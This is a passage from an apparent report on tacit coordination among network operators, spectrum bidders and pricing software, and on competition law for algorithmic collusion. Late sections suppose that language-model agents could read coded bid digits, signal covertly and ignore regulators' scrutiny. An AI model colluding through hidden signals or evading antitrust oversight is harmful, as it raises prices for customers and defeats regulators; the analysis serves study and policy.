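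Switching was useful when the other traffic shifted between the two links. Its value depended on how long each shift lasted compared with the one second a controller needed to detect it. When the traffic shifted every two or three seconds or faster, controllers that switched readily always reacted too late and made losses worse. When shifts lasted between 5 and 30 seconds, a switching probability of 50% worked better than 5% or 10%. With longer intervals, switching less readily worked better again.

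An operator can benefit from randomisation before its rivals adopt it. When only 5% of the controlled traffic used it, that traffic lost about 40% as much data as the rest. As more controllers adopted it, losses fell for everyone. This differs from a shared radio band, where restraint lasts only under a threat of punishment.

The size of these effects in real networks is less certain. In the main experiments, controllers directed at least half of the traffic, a share that Gao and colleagues considered plausible for the near future but not yet reached in 2006. They also assumed that senders don't slow down when data is lost, but much internet traffic does, which would reduce the losses.

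### Two providers that overload each other

Neighbouring providers can set off a cycle when each tries to protect its own network. Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2005), in *Negotiation-Based Routing Between Neighboring ISPs*, give an example in which provider A sends traffic to provider B over three links. The middle link fails, and two flows of traffic, x and y, need a new path:

1. A moves both flows to the bottom link, which overloads B's network.
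2. B uses a BGP signal to ask for x on the top link instead. This overloads A's network.
3. A moves x back to the bottom link, and B is overloaded again.

Both networks could carry the traffic if A moved y to the top link and left x on the bottom one. But B does not know that x is the flow causing trouble for A, and A does not know how much traffic B can handle at each link.

Mahajan and colleagues adapted the example from a real incident between two large providers, which lasted two days until their staff worked out a solution by hand. The researchers learned of the incident through a private communication and do not name the providers. The incident is still better evidence than a simulation that such cycles can occur and that operators may take a long time to end them.

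Nexit, a proposed remedy, is software with which two providers agree on a link for each traffic flow. Each provider rates every option from −10 to 10, where 0 is the outcome it expects without a deal. The ratings don't reveal the provider's costs or reasons. The providers exchange their lists and take turns proposing the option with the highest combined rating. They can revise their ratings as the agreed flows fill the links, and either can stop when it sees no further gain.

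In the example, A rates x on the top link at −1 and is indifferent to the other options. After A and B agree to leave x on the bottom link, B raises its rating for y on the top link to 1. B proposes that option, A accepts, and neither network is overloaded. If they had first agreed to put y on the bottom link, one network would have been overloaded, so even honest bargaining can miss the best solution.

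Mahajan and colleagues tested Nexit in simulations based on the measured networks of 65 providers. In normal operation it reduced the total distance that traffic travelled by only about 4% for a typical pair of providers, but no provider lost from negotiating. A central planner could have reduced the distance only slightly more, and its plan would have left about a third of the providers worse off than with no deal, some by more than 30%.

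Negotiation helped much more after a link failure. With standard routing, the worst increase in load on the sender's network was more than twice the achievable minimum in half of the cases, and more than five times the minimum in a tenth. Negotiation brought it close to the minimum in most cases. When the sender optimised its routes only for itself, the worst increase on the receiver's network was more than double that under standard routing in a tenth of cases.

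In these tests, a provider that knew its partner's preference ratings and exaggerated its own gained less than it would have by being honest, because the partner found nothing more to gain and ended the talks early. Mahajan and colleagues tried only a few ways of cheating, however, and do not claim that all cheating fails.

The researchers had to estimate traffic from city populations and link capacities from that traffic. They compared routes with and without a deal, but did not let two agents react to each other over time. The claim that negotiation prevents oscillation is therefore based on the design, in which neither provider moves a flow without the other's consent. Nexit covers only two providers at a time, and a deal between them could still push traffic onto a third. In June 2006, NANOG, a group of North American network operators, heard a follow-up proposal called Wiser, which also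 chooses paths based on both providers' preferences (NANOG, 2006).

### Telling oscillation from retaliation

In the cycles described here, each agent reacts only to the routes or load it observes, and would react the same way if a broken cable had caused them. It also expects an immediate gain from each move, as in a price cycle, whereas retaliation involves a loss. A provider whose links fill up every time it reroutes traffic may still suspect its rival of filling them on purpose.

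An operator can test whether a rival is oscillating or punishing it by keeping its own traffic where it is for a while. In the example with two links, an oscillating agent would move to the free link and stay there. The test works even in bad gadget, where the routes settle if network 1 keeps to its direct link, though network 1 then gives up the route it prefers. A rival punishing an earlier breach would have no reason to stop just because the operator had stopped moving its traffic.

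Mistaking an accident for a deliberate act can start a conflict, for instance if an agent with a trigger strategy punishes a surge of rerouted traffic. Nexit's rules reduce this risk by requiring notice. A provider whose link fails may reroute its traffic immediately, as long as it also asks to renegotiate. If it changes its routes without asking, its partner can withdraw some or all of the concessions it made in return.

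## Signals and retaliation in spectrum auctions and peering disputes

Operators sometimes deliberately harm a rival to make it back down. The most detailed records of this come from radio licence auctions, where regulators published the bids. Humans chose most of these bids, usually under rules that banned bidders from talking to each other.

### Market numbers in the last three digits

Since 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has sold licences in simultaneous ascending auctions. All licences are open for bidding at once, and in each round a bidder can raise the price of any of them by at least a set minimum, often 10%. The auction ends when a round passes without a new bid. In the DEF auction, which ran from August 1996 to January 1997, 153 bidders competed for 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. After every round, the FCC published each bid and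 the bidder's name.

Bids could run to millions of dollars, so a bidder could use the last three digits to name a market at almost no cost. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, reconstruct a contest between US West and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378:

1. In round 59, US West bid $875,000 for Rochester. It also bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the high bidder at $287,000 since round 24.
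2. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 and then bid $963,000 for Rochester.
3. In round 64, US West bid $1,059,000 for Rochester. It also bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod's bid stood at $56,000.
4. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for $69,000 and stopped bidding for Rochester.

These two attacks raised McLeod's bids by $71,000. Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that they cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid it both times. US West only risked having to buy a licence it had shown no interest in, whereas punishing a rival in a shared radio band hurts both sides.

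Mercury PCS used the final digits of its bids to propose a trade to High Plains Wireless, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998). The two companies were bidding against each other for Lubbock, Texas (market 264), and High Plains had been the high bidder in neighbouring Amarillo (market 013) since round 68. In round 117, Mercury placed a Lubbock bid ending in 013 to warn High Plains that it could bid for Amarillo. In round 121, it bid for Amarillo, with a bid ending in 264. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock in round 128, although it had been willing to pay more, and Mercury then stopped bidding for Amarillo.

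The FCC proposed a $650,000 penalty in its notice *Mercury PCS II, LLC*. The Department of Justice sued Mercury and two other firms for reaching illegal agreements through their bids. All three settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits*. Mercury's settlement barred it for ten years from putting licence codes into its bids. The government did not seek damages because it judged a full trial too expensive and too risky.

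### How common retaliation was, and what it did to prices

A bidder can retaliate without a coded bid. In the same auction, NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast suddenly bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, where NextWave had been the high bidder for over 100 rounds. The 011 was NorthCoast's usual signature, not a code. NextWave paid $256,000 more than its earlier bid to get Harrisburg back, and NorthCoast won Canton in the next round.

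Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for retaliation. A bid counted as retaliation only if the target had just outbid the retaliator elsewhere and the retaliator had shown no recent interest in the market it attacked. They checked the candidates by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of them with codes. In 19 bouts, the retaliator won the licence it wanted within five rounds. They left out cases in which a rival gave way at once and no code made the motive clear, so they probably missed some of the most effective threats.

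Six bidders started most of the bouts and won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three frequency blocks, they paid an average of $2.52 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. Sprint, which paid high prices, accounts for part of this difference. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate that the six paid $3.06 and the other bidders $4.41, a discount of 31%. The third block, which the FCC reserved for small firms, had stiffer competition, and the two groups' unadjusted averages there were almost the same.

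The licences that bidders won through retaliation were not unusually cheap. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that the government lost between $12 million and $18 million on them, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But bidders retaliate where a rival is already pushing up the price. If threats work, the savings appear on licences that rivals never contest. The six bidders that signalled paid lower prices, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they may also have been better at choosing cheap licences.

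### An even split in two rounds

Bidders can also keep prices low by each bidding for fewer items. Reitsma, Stone and colleagues, in *Self-enforcing Strategic Demand Reduction*, give the example of two bidders with $15 each and two items that each bidder values at $10. If both bid for both items, the price rises until neither can afford two, and each gets one for $8. If each bids for only one item from the start, each gets it for $1 and makes a profit of $9 instead of $2.

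In Germany's October 1999 auction of ten frequency blocks, Mannesmann opened with DM 36.36 million for each of blocks 1 to 5, DM 40 million for each of blocks 6 to 9, and more for the larger tenth block. A new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last, so outbidding Mannesmann on blocks 1 to 5 would take almost exactly DM 40 million each, the same amount it had bid for each of blocks 6 to 9. In the second round, T-Mobil bid DM 40.01 million for each of the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid in the third round, so each firm got five blocks, for a combined total of about DM 416 million. Klemperer quotes a T-Mobil manager who denied any agreement but said the firm "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer".

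Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, argue that this result required no collusion. The two smaller operators already had plenty of spectrum and would drop out at a low price. The two large ones placed about the same value on the blocks as each other, and each extra block was worth less to them than the one before. Under the rules, a bidder that reduced its demand could not raise it again, so T-Mobil's retreat to five blocks was binding. They prove that in a simplified version of this auction, an even split at a low price is the only outcome in which each firm always acts in its own interest. They had advised one of the bidders, which gave them a reason to favour an innocent explanation. Even in their account, Mannesmann's opening prices helped the two firms decide who would take which half.

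The same two firms did much worse in Germany's auction of third-generation licences in 2000. Seven bidders competed for 12 blocks, and when one quit, the other six could have stopped with two blocks each. But Mannesmann and T-Mobil kept bidding for three, and settled for two each only after the price had risen further, according to CNN Money's *German phone auction ends* (2000). The Irish Times' *German marathon mobile phone licence auction ends* reported that the sale raised DM 98.8 billion. Rivals that have coordinated once may not do so again when more firms are competing and the prize is larger.

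### Countermeasures in the auction rules

The FCC bars competing bidders from discussing their strategies. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (1998) proposed fining US West $1.2 million for discussing its plans for Olympia, Washington, with a competitor during the DEF auction. But the ban cannot stop firms from communicating through their bids. *Making More from Less* (Weber, 1997) uses examples from the first large US auction of mobile licences to show how bidders could coordinate to reduce their demand without any contact outside the auction.

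The FCC therefore changed what bidders could enter and see. From its sixteenth auction on, they had to pick from a short list of amounts, typically nine, which made it impossible to choose the last digits. In 2008 the FCC also began to hide bidders' identities until the auction ended. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared four large sales:

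| Auction | Fixed amounts | Hidden identities | Bids above the minimum | Likely bouts of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | no | no | 48.7% | not counted |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | yes | no | 1.1% | not counted |
| AWS-1, 2006 | yes | no | 1.5% | 38 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | yes | yes | 0.03% | 17 |

Fixed bid amounts stopped bidders from putting codes in their bids, but not from retaliating. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also made its only bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been the high bidder since round 62. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again.

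Hiding identities seems to have worked better. The number of likely bouts of retaliation fell by more than half from 2006 to 2008, although the number of bids more than doubled. The 17 cases in 2008 may be coincidences, since bidders could not see whom they were bidding against. If so, chance would explain about eight of the 2006 cases, and the other 30 would probably be real retaliation. Bajari and Yeo warn that the licences, the firms and the minimum prices also differed between the auctions. The 2008 figure for bids above the minimum shows little about behaviour, because the FCC accepted only one amount per round for most licences that year.

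*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) concludes more firmly that the reforms substantially curbed tacit coordination. Some bidders had opposed anonymity. MetroPCS argued that it would hurt small firms, because their lenders look at who else is bidding to judge what a licence is worth. The FCC had also considered hiding identities in 2006, but decided to do so only if competition looked weak, meaning that total demand was less than three times supply. Demand came to 3.04 times supply, so identities were not hidden.

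Keeping bids secret during an auction does not prevent collusion when the bids themselves contain the threat of retaliation. Klemperer describes auctions in which each buyer submits a full schedule of prices and quantities, and everyone pays the lowest winning price. Each buyer can offer very high prices for any quantity up to slightly less than its agreed share. Everyone then pays that high price if one buyer tries to take more than its share, but not if all keep to their shares. Klemperer reports that the British energy regulator believed this kind of implicit collusion had become established in the wholesale electricity market.

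*The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (Kasberger and Teytelboym, 2024) shows that this new format, already used in several European spectrum sales, allows "risk-free collusion" if bidders are similar enough. The paper proposes a different rule on how bidders may change their demand that would prevent this collusion.

### Software bidders that divide the licences

Reitsma and colleagues built bidding agents for a detailed simulation of Auction 35, with 422 licences in 195 markets. Five agents represented the large national operators, and another five represented the many small bidders and would pay only about 75% as much. The large operators' agents did not exchange messages, and their estimates of each other's budgets and valuations could be wrong by up to 20%.

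The agents followed a written strategy:

1. Bid for any licence you want that no other large operator holds. The first large operator to become high bidder owns the licence.
2. Take back any licence that a small bidder captures from you.
3. If you have much less of what you wanted than the others do, take some of their licences until your share is fair.
4. If another large operator takes more than its fair share, punish it by driving up prices in the markets it wants.

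When all five agents used this strategy, they earned significantly more than when each bid for the most profitable set it could afford. An agent that abandoned the strategy did worse than one that kept to it. The researchers wrote the strategy rather than having the agents learn it, but a firm could also write it and follow it without contacting anyone. The strategy depends on knowing which licences the other large operators hold, so anonymous bidding should disrupt it.

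Operators can hardly train a learning agent on real spectrum auctions. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that national sales take place only once every few years, under rules that can fill more than 50 pages. Experiments with learning bidders therefore use much simpler auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), found that Q-learning agents held their bids down more when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that this finding comes entirely from Q-learning, whereas the main software on large auction platforms works out how to spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

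### Disconnection and congestion as threats

Networks that exchange traffic can threaten to cut the link between them. If one does, customers who buy service only from that network can't reach those who buy only from the other. Suppose network A demands 3 a day from network B for a link that has been free. While the link is down, A loses 2 a day in refunds and departing customers, and B loses 5. If B expects A to hold out, B is better off paying. But if B can reach A's customers through a third network for 1 a day, it can ignore the threat. AboveNet found such a route through Verio after it lost its link to PSINet.

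In October 2005 Level 3, a large internet provider, cut its free link to Cogent, a cheaper rival, because it no longer considered their exchange of traffic balanced. Cogent responded by offering a year's free service to Level 3 customers who had lost access to Cogent's network. Level 3 restored the link after about two days, and the two companies agreed on new terms by the end of the month. Neither could keep up the dispute for long because both had customers to lose.

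A network can also put pressure on a rival by declining to expand a link as traffic grows, so that the link slows down at busy hours. This congestion harms both sides less than disconnection and can continue for months. The network can easily deny that it is deliberate, because the rival's own growing traffic helps fill the link. In late 2013 the links that carried Netflix's video to Comcast's customers filled up, and each company blamed the other. Netflix agreed in February 2014 to pay Comcast for a direct connection, and its speeds soon recovered.

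In April 2025, consumer and digital-rights groups brought a similar dispute to the German regulator. They accused Deutsche Telekom of keeping some of its links too small so that online services would pay for better ones. The company denied this. An outsider who measures only the congestion can't tell whether an operator is deliberately restricting capacity or disagrees with another company over who should pay for an upgrade.

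### What would change with agents

Software's speed would matter less in auctions than in disputes between networks, because the rounds set the pace of an auction. In the later part of Auction 35, people already placed 45% of their bids in the first minute of a 40-minute round, according to Reitsma and colleagues. In a dispute between networks, an agent could slow a link for a few minutes and restore it as soon as the rival gave in. Such a short punishment would do less harm than the two-day cut of 2005, so an operator might use it more often.

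The auction bidders needed little patience because a successful punishment cost them nothing. In a peering dispute, patience helps, as in other bargaining, but customers stay disconnected while two patient agents hold out. Human managers hear from those customers, which gives them a reason to settle.

Agents with better memory could make anonymous bidding less effective. Cramton and Schwartz needed a program to find retaliation after the event, but an agent could run such a search after every round. It might also identify anonymous bidders by their habits in past auctions, much as GatorWings' software recognised its opponents, though nobody appears to have tested this.

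Agents differ in how well they could read a hidden signal. A Q-learning agent responds only to the information its designers include in its table, so if they round prices to the nearest thousand, a code such as 378 disappears. A language model reads the full number and may have learned what such codes meant in the 1990s. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which studies language models as sellers, counts even a one-cent price cut in a stalled market as a possible invitation to cooperate. Human bidders had a reason to avoid obvious codes. AT&T used one early in the DEF auction but afterwards retaliated only without them. Cramton and Schwartz suggest this was probably because it had much to lose if the FCC noticed. An agent instructed only to maximise its profit in the auction would not consider that risk.

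Such agents could still signal if bids were limited to fixed amounts. With nine choices per bid, three bids can form 729 combinations, enough to identify any of the 493 markets. But each step up the list of allowed amounts adds roughly 10% to the price of a licence, whereas US West's code added $378 to a bid of $313,000. If the auctioneer accepts only one amount per licence, as the FCC mostly did in 2008, bidders can signal only through which licences they bid for and when.

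## Competition law on coordination by software

The US government treated Mercury PCS's coded bids as an offer that High Plains had accepted, so it could sue Mercury PCS over them. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals to agree to restrict competition, but each firm may watch the others and respond. Two pricing agents that separately learn to keep prices high may therefore cost customers as much as a cartel would, without breaking the law. Judges distinguished agreement from independent response for firms run by people, and they have only begun to apply that distinction to software.

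### Where adaptation ends and agreement begins

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans firms from restricting competition through agreements or "concerted practices". In the Dyestuffs case of 1972, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". In Suiker Unie, a 1975 case about sugar producers, the Court added that a firm must not contact a rival, even indirectly, to influence the rival's conduct or reveal its own plans. Firms may still adapt "intelligently" to what their rivals do or are likely to do.

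Authorities rarely find a written agreement, so they often have to infer one. In Wood Pulp (1993), the Court held that similar prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Coordination is much easier to prove when rivals have been in contact. Five Dutch mobile operators met once in June 2001 and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. In T-Mobile Netherlands (2009), the Court held that one meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. If firms exchange information and stay in the market, an authority may presume that they use what they learned, unless the firms prove otherwise.

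Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, sets out how courts apply it. The plaintiff must show that there was an agreement, meaning a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Price fixing and market division between competitors are illegal "per se", so the plaintiff need not prove any harm. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

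Under American law, it is legal for rivals to knowingly follow each other's prices without an agreement, which is called conscious parallelism. A plaintiff who relies on parallel conduct to prove a conspiracy must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of an actual understanding. The Third Circuit notes that in a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that the firms are watching each other.

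Two of the leading American cases involve telephone companies. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, customers accused the large regional companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint in 2007 because each company could have had its own reasons not to enter the others' territories. In 2015 the appeals court in Chicago rejected a claim that AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon had conspired to raise the price of a text message. The court reasoned that the carriers might well have followed each other's price increases, but that the customers had no adequate evidence of an agreement.

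### People agree and software carries it out

The simplest case for an authority is when managers make a deal and use software to keep to it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, admitted to the US Justice Department that he had agreed on prices with rivals and written code to apply them. The next year, the UK authority fined Trod, a British seller, £163,371 for similar conduct. The law firm Bristows points out that in such cases people made the illegal agreement and the software only monitored and aligned the prices. The authority has to prove the agreement, and the firms are liable for it. In the United States, the managers can also go to prison.

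A case is harder to prove if only one operator tells its agent to seek high prices jointly with a rival, and the rival's agent goes along because it has learned that this is profitable. A US prosecutor would have to show that the rival accepted an invitation to coordinate prices, not just that it charged more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces US antitrust law, can challenge an invitation that nobody accepts, but under a different statute and without criminal penalties.

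Written instructions to a language model could be very good evidence of a plan to coordinate, but such evidence would not exist in every case. The agents tested by Fish and colleagues reached high prices when told to pursue long-run profit, which any firm may lawfully do.

### Rivals that use the same vendor's agent

Most of the litigation so far concerns software that several competitors buy from one vendor. Lawyers describe an illegal arrangement of this kind as a wheel, in which the vendor is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each customer.

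Two American appeals courts have considered this question for the same product, a program that recommends hotel room prices and is now owned by Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit, guests of Las Vegas hotels lost their case in August 2025 (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*). They had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for the software together restrained trade. The court answered that each hotel was still as free to undercut the others as before. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might then all charge for a late check-out, but they would still compete. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

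Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels had more success. In July 2026 the Third Circuit let their case proceed, the first time a federal appeals court had done so for a claim of algorithmic price fixing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests alleged that:

- the hotels continuously sent Cendyn confidential data on prices and occupancy, and it used the data of all of them to advise each one;
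- they accepted its recommendations 90% of the time, and staff needed special permission to override one;
- between 2017 and 2019 their occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%;
- an executive of the vendor had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The court found the pricing hard to explain without an understanding between the casinos, because a casino normally wants full rooms so that guests will gamble. It wrote that it could "think of no other explanation", which is too strong. Simulations in this field produce high prices without any agreement. Room prices could also have become more important to the casinos, because gambling fell from about 72% of their revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019, according to the court's footnote. At this stage, however, the guests only had to make a plausible claim.

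The conflict between the two rulings is narrower than the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) suggests by calling it a split between the courts. The Las Vegas guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if they had. The court also accepted that rivals break the law if they agree to follow a vendor's advice, even if the advice is not binding. It left open whether a firm may let a vendor make binding pricing decisions for it. A plaintiff in either court would therefore want to show that rivals pooled their data and shared a commitment to follow the resulting advice.

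The US Justice Department and the FTC have asked for a stricter approach. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that competitors' common use of a pricing algorithm can be illegal per se even if the competitors use its output only as a starting point and charge different prices. In the agencies' view, a vendor can invite competitors to act jointly, and a competitor can accept by signing the vendor's contract.

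In Europe, the closest precedent is the Eturas case of 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian online booking system sent the travel agencies using it a message that it would cap their discounts at 3%, and changed the software to apply the cap. The Court of Justice held that an authority could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. The vendor can also be liable. In 2015 the Court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in markets where it did not trade.

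Several mobile operators could buy roaming or wholesale-pricing software from the same supplier. If the supplier's agent used operator A's confidential discounts to advise operator B, a competition authority would have good evidence for a case. The case would be much weaker if the supplier kept each operator's data separate and the identical agents merely reacted in the same way. Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries suggests that this second situation may also matter economically, but bids that move together do not prove that the owners had an agreement.

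### The RealPage settlement and the new state laws

In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, alleging that it had used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that included three years of supervision by a monitor (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The court approved the settlement on 18 May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). In 2026 it also approved settlements with two large landlords in the same suit, Greystar and LivCor.

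The settlement treats the data that the software uses to recommend a rent differently from the data that trains it. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competitors' confidential data.
- Confidential data used for training must be at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate the effects of location for any area smaller than a state.
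- RealPage must remove or redesign features that held back price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company may also no longer survey landlords for confidential data or lead discussions among them about pricing strategy based on such data. The law firm Taft nevertheless tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before. The terms leave a clear gap for learning agents. The agents of Fish and colleagues charged high prices without seeing confidential data about their rivals, so they would have satisfied every limit on such data.

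California amended its antitrust law in October 2025 through AB 325, effective January 2026. The statute defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence "a price or commercial term". Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains that commercial terms include the level of service, availability and output. A tool that advised two mobile operators on how much capacity to offer could therefore fall under the law even if it never set a price.

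Using such a tool is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. In practice, AB 325 changes what a plaintiff must plead. A complaint need not contain facts that tend to exclude independent action, which federal plaintiffs generally must plead, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). AB 325 also forbids coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendation, which might apply to a vendor that penalised customers for overriding it. The law does not affect firms' own pricing tools, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes. A companion law, SB 763, raised the penalties.

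An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have gone further by covering people who knew or should have known what a common algorithm was doing. Lawmakers also dropped a proposed ban on algorithms that use competitors' confidential data.

*AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Smith, points out that New York's law of the same month, A1417B, is stricter but covers only rental housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines several owners' data, and it does not require separate proof of a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. The law does not apply to network operators, but it shows how a legislature can remove that requirement.

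### Agents that learn without exchanging messages

Suppose that two operators buy different software, tell no one about it and never communicate, and that their agents learn to keep prices high. Under Article 101, an authority would have to show that concertation was the only plausible explanation for the high prices. The simulations provide another explanation by showing that agents can reach high prices on their own, and each new demonstration of this makes it harder to infer a secret agreement from high prices.

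The tests that economists use to detect collusion in simulations can show that an agent punishes price cuts, but that is not enough to prove an infringement, because a firm may lawfully respond to a rival's price cut with its own. An American plaintiff would also be unable to show a conscious commitment between the firms. As the law stands, probably nobody would be liable under Article 101 TFEU or Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

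Public behaviour can still amount to communication. If the agents used the digits of their prices to propose a division of customers, as bidders did in the US licence auctions, an authority could treat the exchange as an invitation and an acceptance. It would then need to show that the digits carried a message the other side understood, which is hard if the agents developed the signalling code themselves.

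EU law can also address coordination through Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The guidelines of the European Commission (2026) confirm that two or more firms can hold such a position together. In Airtours (2002), a merger case, an EU court set three conditions for joint dominance: the firms can observe each other well enough, they can deter deviations by retaliation, and neither customers nor outside competitors can upset the arrangement. Joint dominance does not require the firms to have agreed on anything, and its conditions are close to those under which trigger strategies hold in repeated games.

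Joint dominance is not illegal in itself, so the authority must also prove an abuse. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the Commission has seldom used Article 102 against tacit coordination but considers that doing so may still be warranted, for instance where firms use algorithms. The guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, so they would fit a case where the agents of three mobile networks all quoted a virtual operator prohibitive wholesale prices better than a case where the agents only overcharged phone customers.

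Telecoms regulators can also impose duties on jointly dominant operators in advance, without proving any abuse, a power that most industries do not face. Spain's regulator did this in 2006, when it found the country's three mobile network operators jointly dominant and required them to open their networks to virtual operators on reasonable terms. An agent that learned on its own to charge high prices could also fall under Article 102 if its owner had no real competitor in an area. The European Commission notes that courts have accepted a single port as a large enough market. It adds that compliance with other legislation does not rule out an abuse, so an operator cannot rely on having followed its sector's rules.

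### Agents that negotiate a lawful deal

Bargaining agents are different because they are supposed to communicate. For example, the agents of operators A and B might be negotiating how to share masts in a rural region. A's agent explains that A cannot release capacity before June because it is planning a sales campaign there. This explanation is useful for the negotiation, but it also reveals A's commercial plans to B.

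In the EU, that message could be enough to start a case. If B received it and stayed in the market, the authority could presume that B took it into account, and B would have to show that it did not. B could use detailed logs for this, for instance to prove that the message never reached the people or software that set its prices. In the United States, the message would probably not be illegal on its own. Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, though an exchange can also be evidence of an agreement, and the Third Circuit regards current price and occupancy data as especially dangerous. If B's agent replied that B would keep its own campaign out of the region, and A's agent accepted, the two would have divided a market, which is a per se offence.

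The Court of Justice held in 1983 that a firm is liable for the actions of a person authorised to act for it, even if its owners and senior managers knew nothing about them. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, which explain how it applies Article 101 to agreements between competitors, compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction. Under the guidelines, a firm cannot escape liability on the ground that an algorithm chose the price. An operator that gave a language model authority to make offers should therefore expect to be held responsible for those offers.

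Liability is less clear if the agent belongs to an outside supplier. In VM Remonts (2016), a contractor used one client's bid to prepare bids for that client's competitors. The Court held that a client is liable for an independent contractor's conduct if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. The experiments with language models would make it harder for an operator to claim that collusion by a badly instructed agent was unforeseeable.

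No court appears to have decided a case in which only agents exchanged the messages. The question is harder under American law because a conspiracy requires a meeting of minds, and it is unclear whose minds met if no employee read the exchange. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a paper for the OECD, lists liability for agents among the questions that need research. The OECD suggests that authorities may have to examine design choices and oversight instead of relying on explicit intent, and that firms could be responsible for careless deployment or missing safeguards.

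The lawful part of the deal can also cause harm. In Armstrong's model, competitors set by contract the termination charge that raises retail prices to the monopoly level. An authority can easily establish that an agreement exists, so the dispute is about its effects. The authority would have to show that the charge weakens retail competition and that the benefits of interconnection do not require it. Competition law can therefore address high prices more easily when agents reach them by bargaining over wholesale charges than when they reach them by learning.

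### Which data operators may exchange

Network operators cannot avoid suspicion of collusion by never speaking to their competitors, because they must exchange traffic, report faults and agree on technical settings, and EU and US law oblige them to interconnect. Many also share masts or radio equipment to save money. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) describes how permissive rules on information sharing can help cartels and tacit collusion, while strict rules can discourage useful cooperation.

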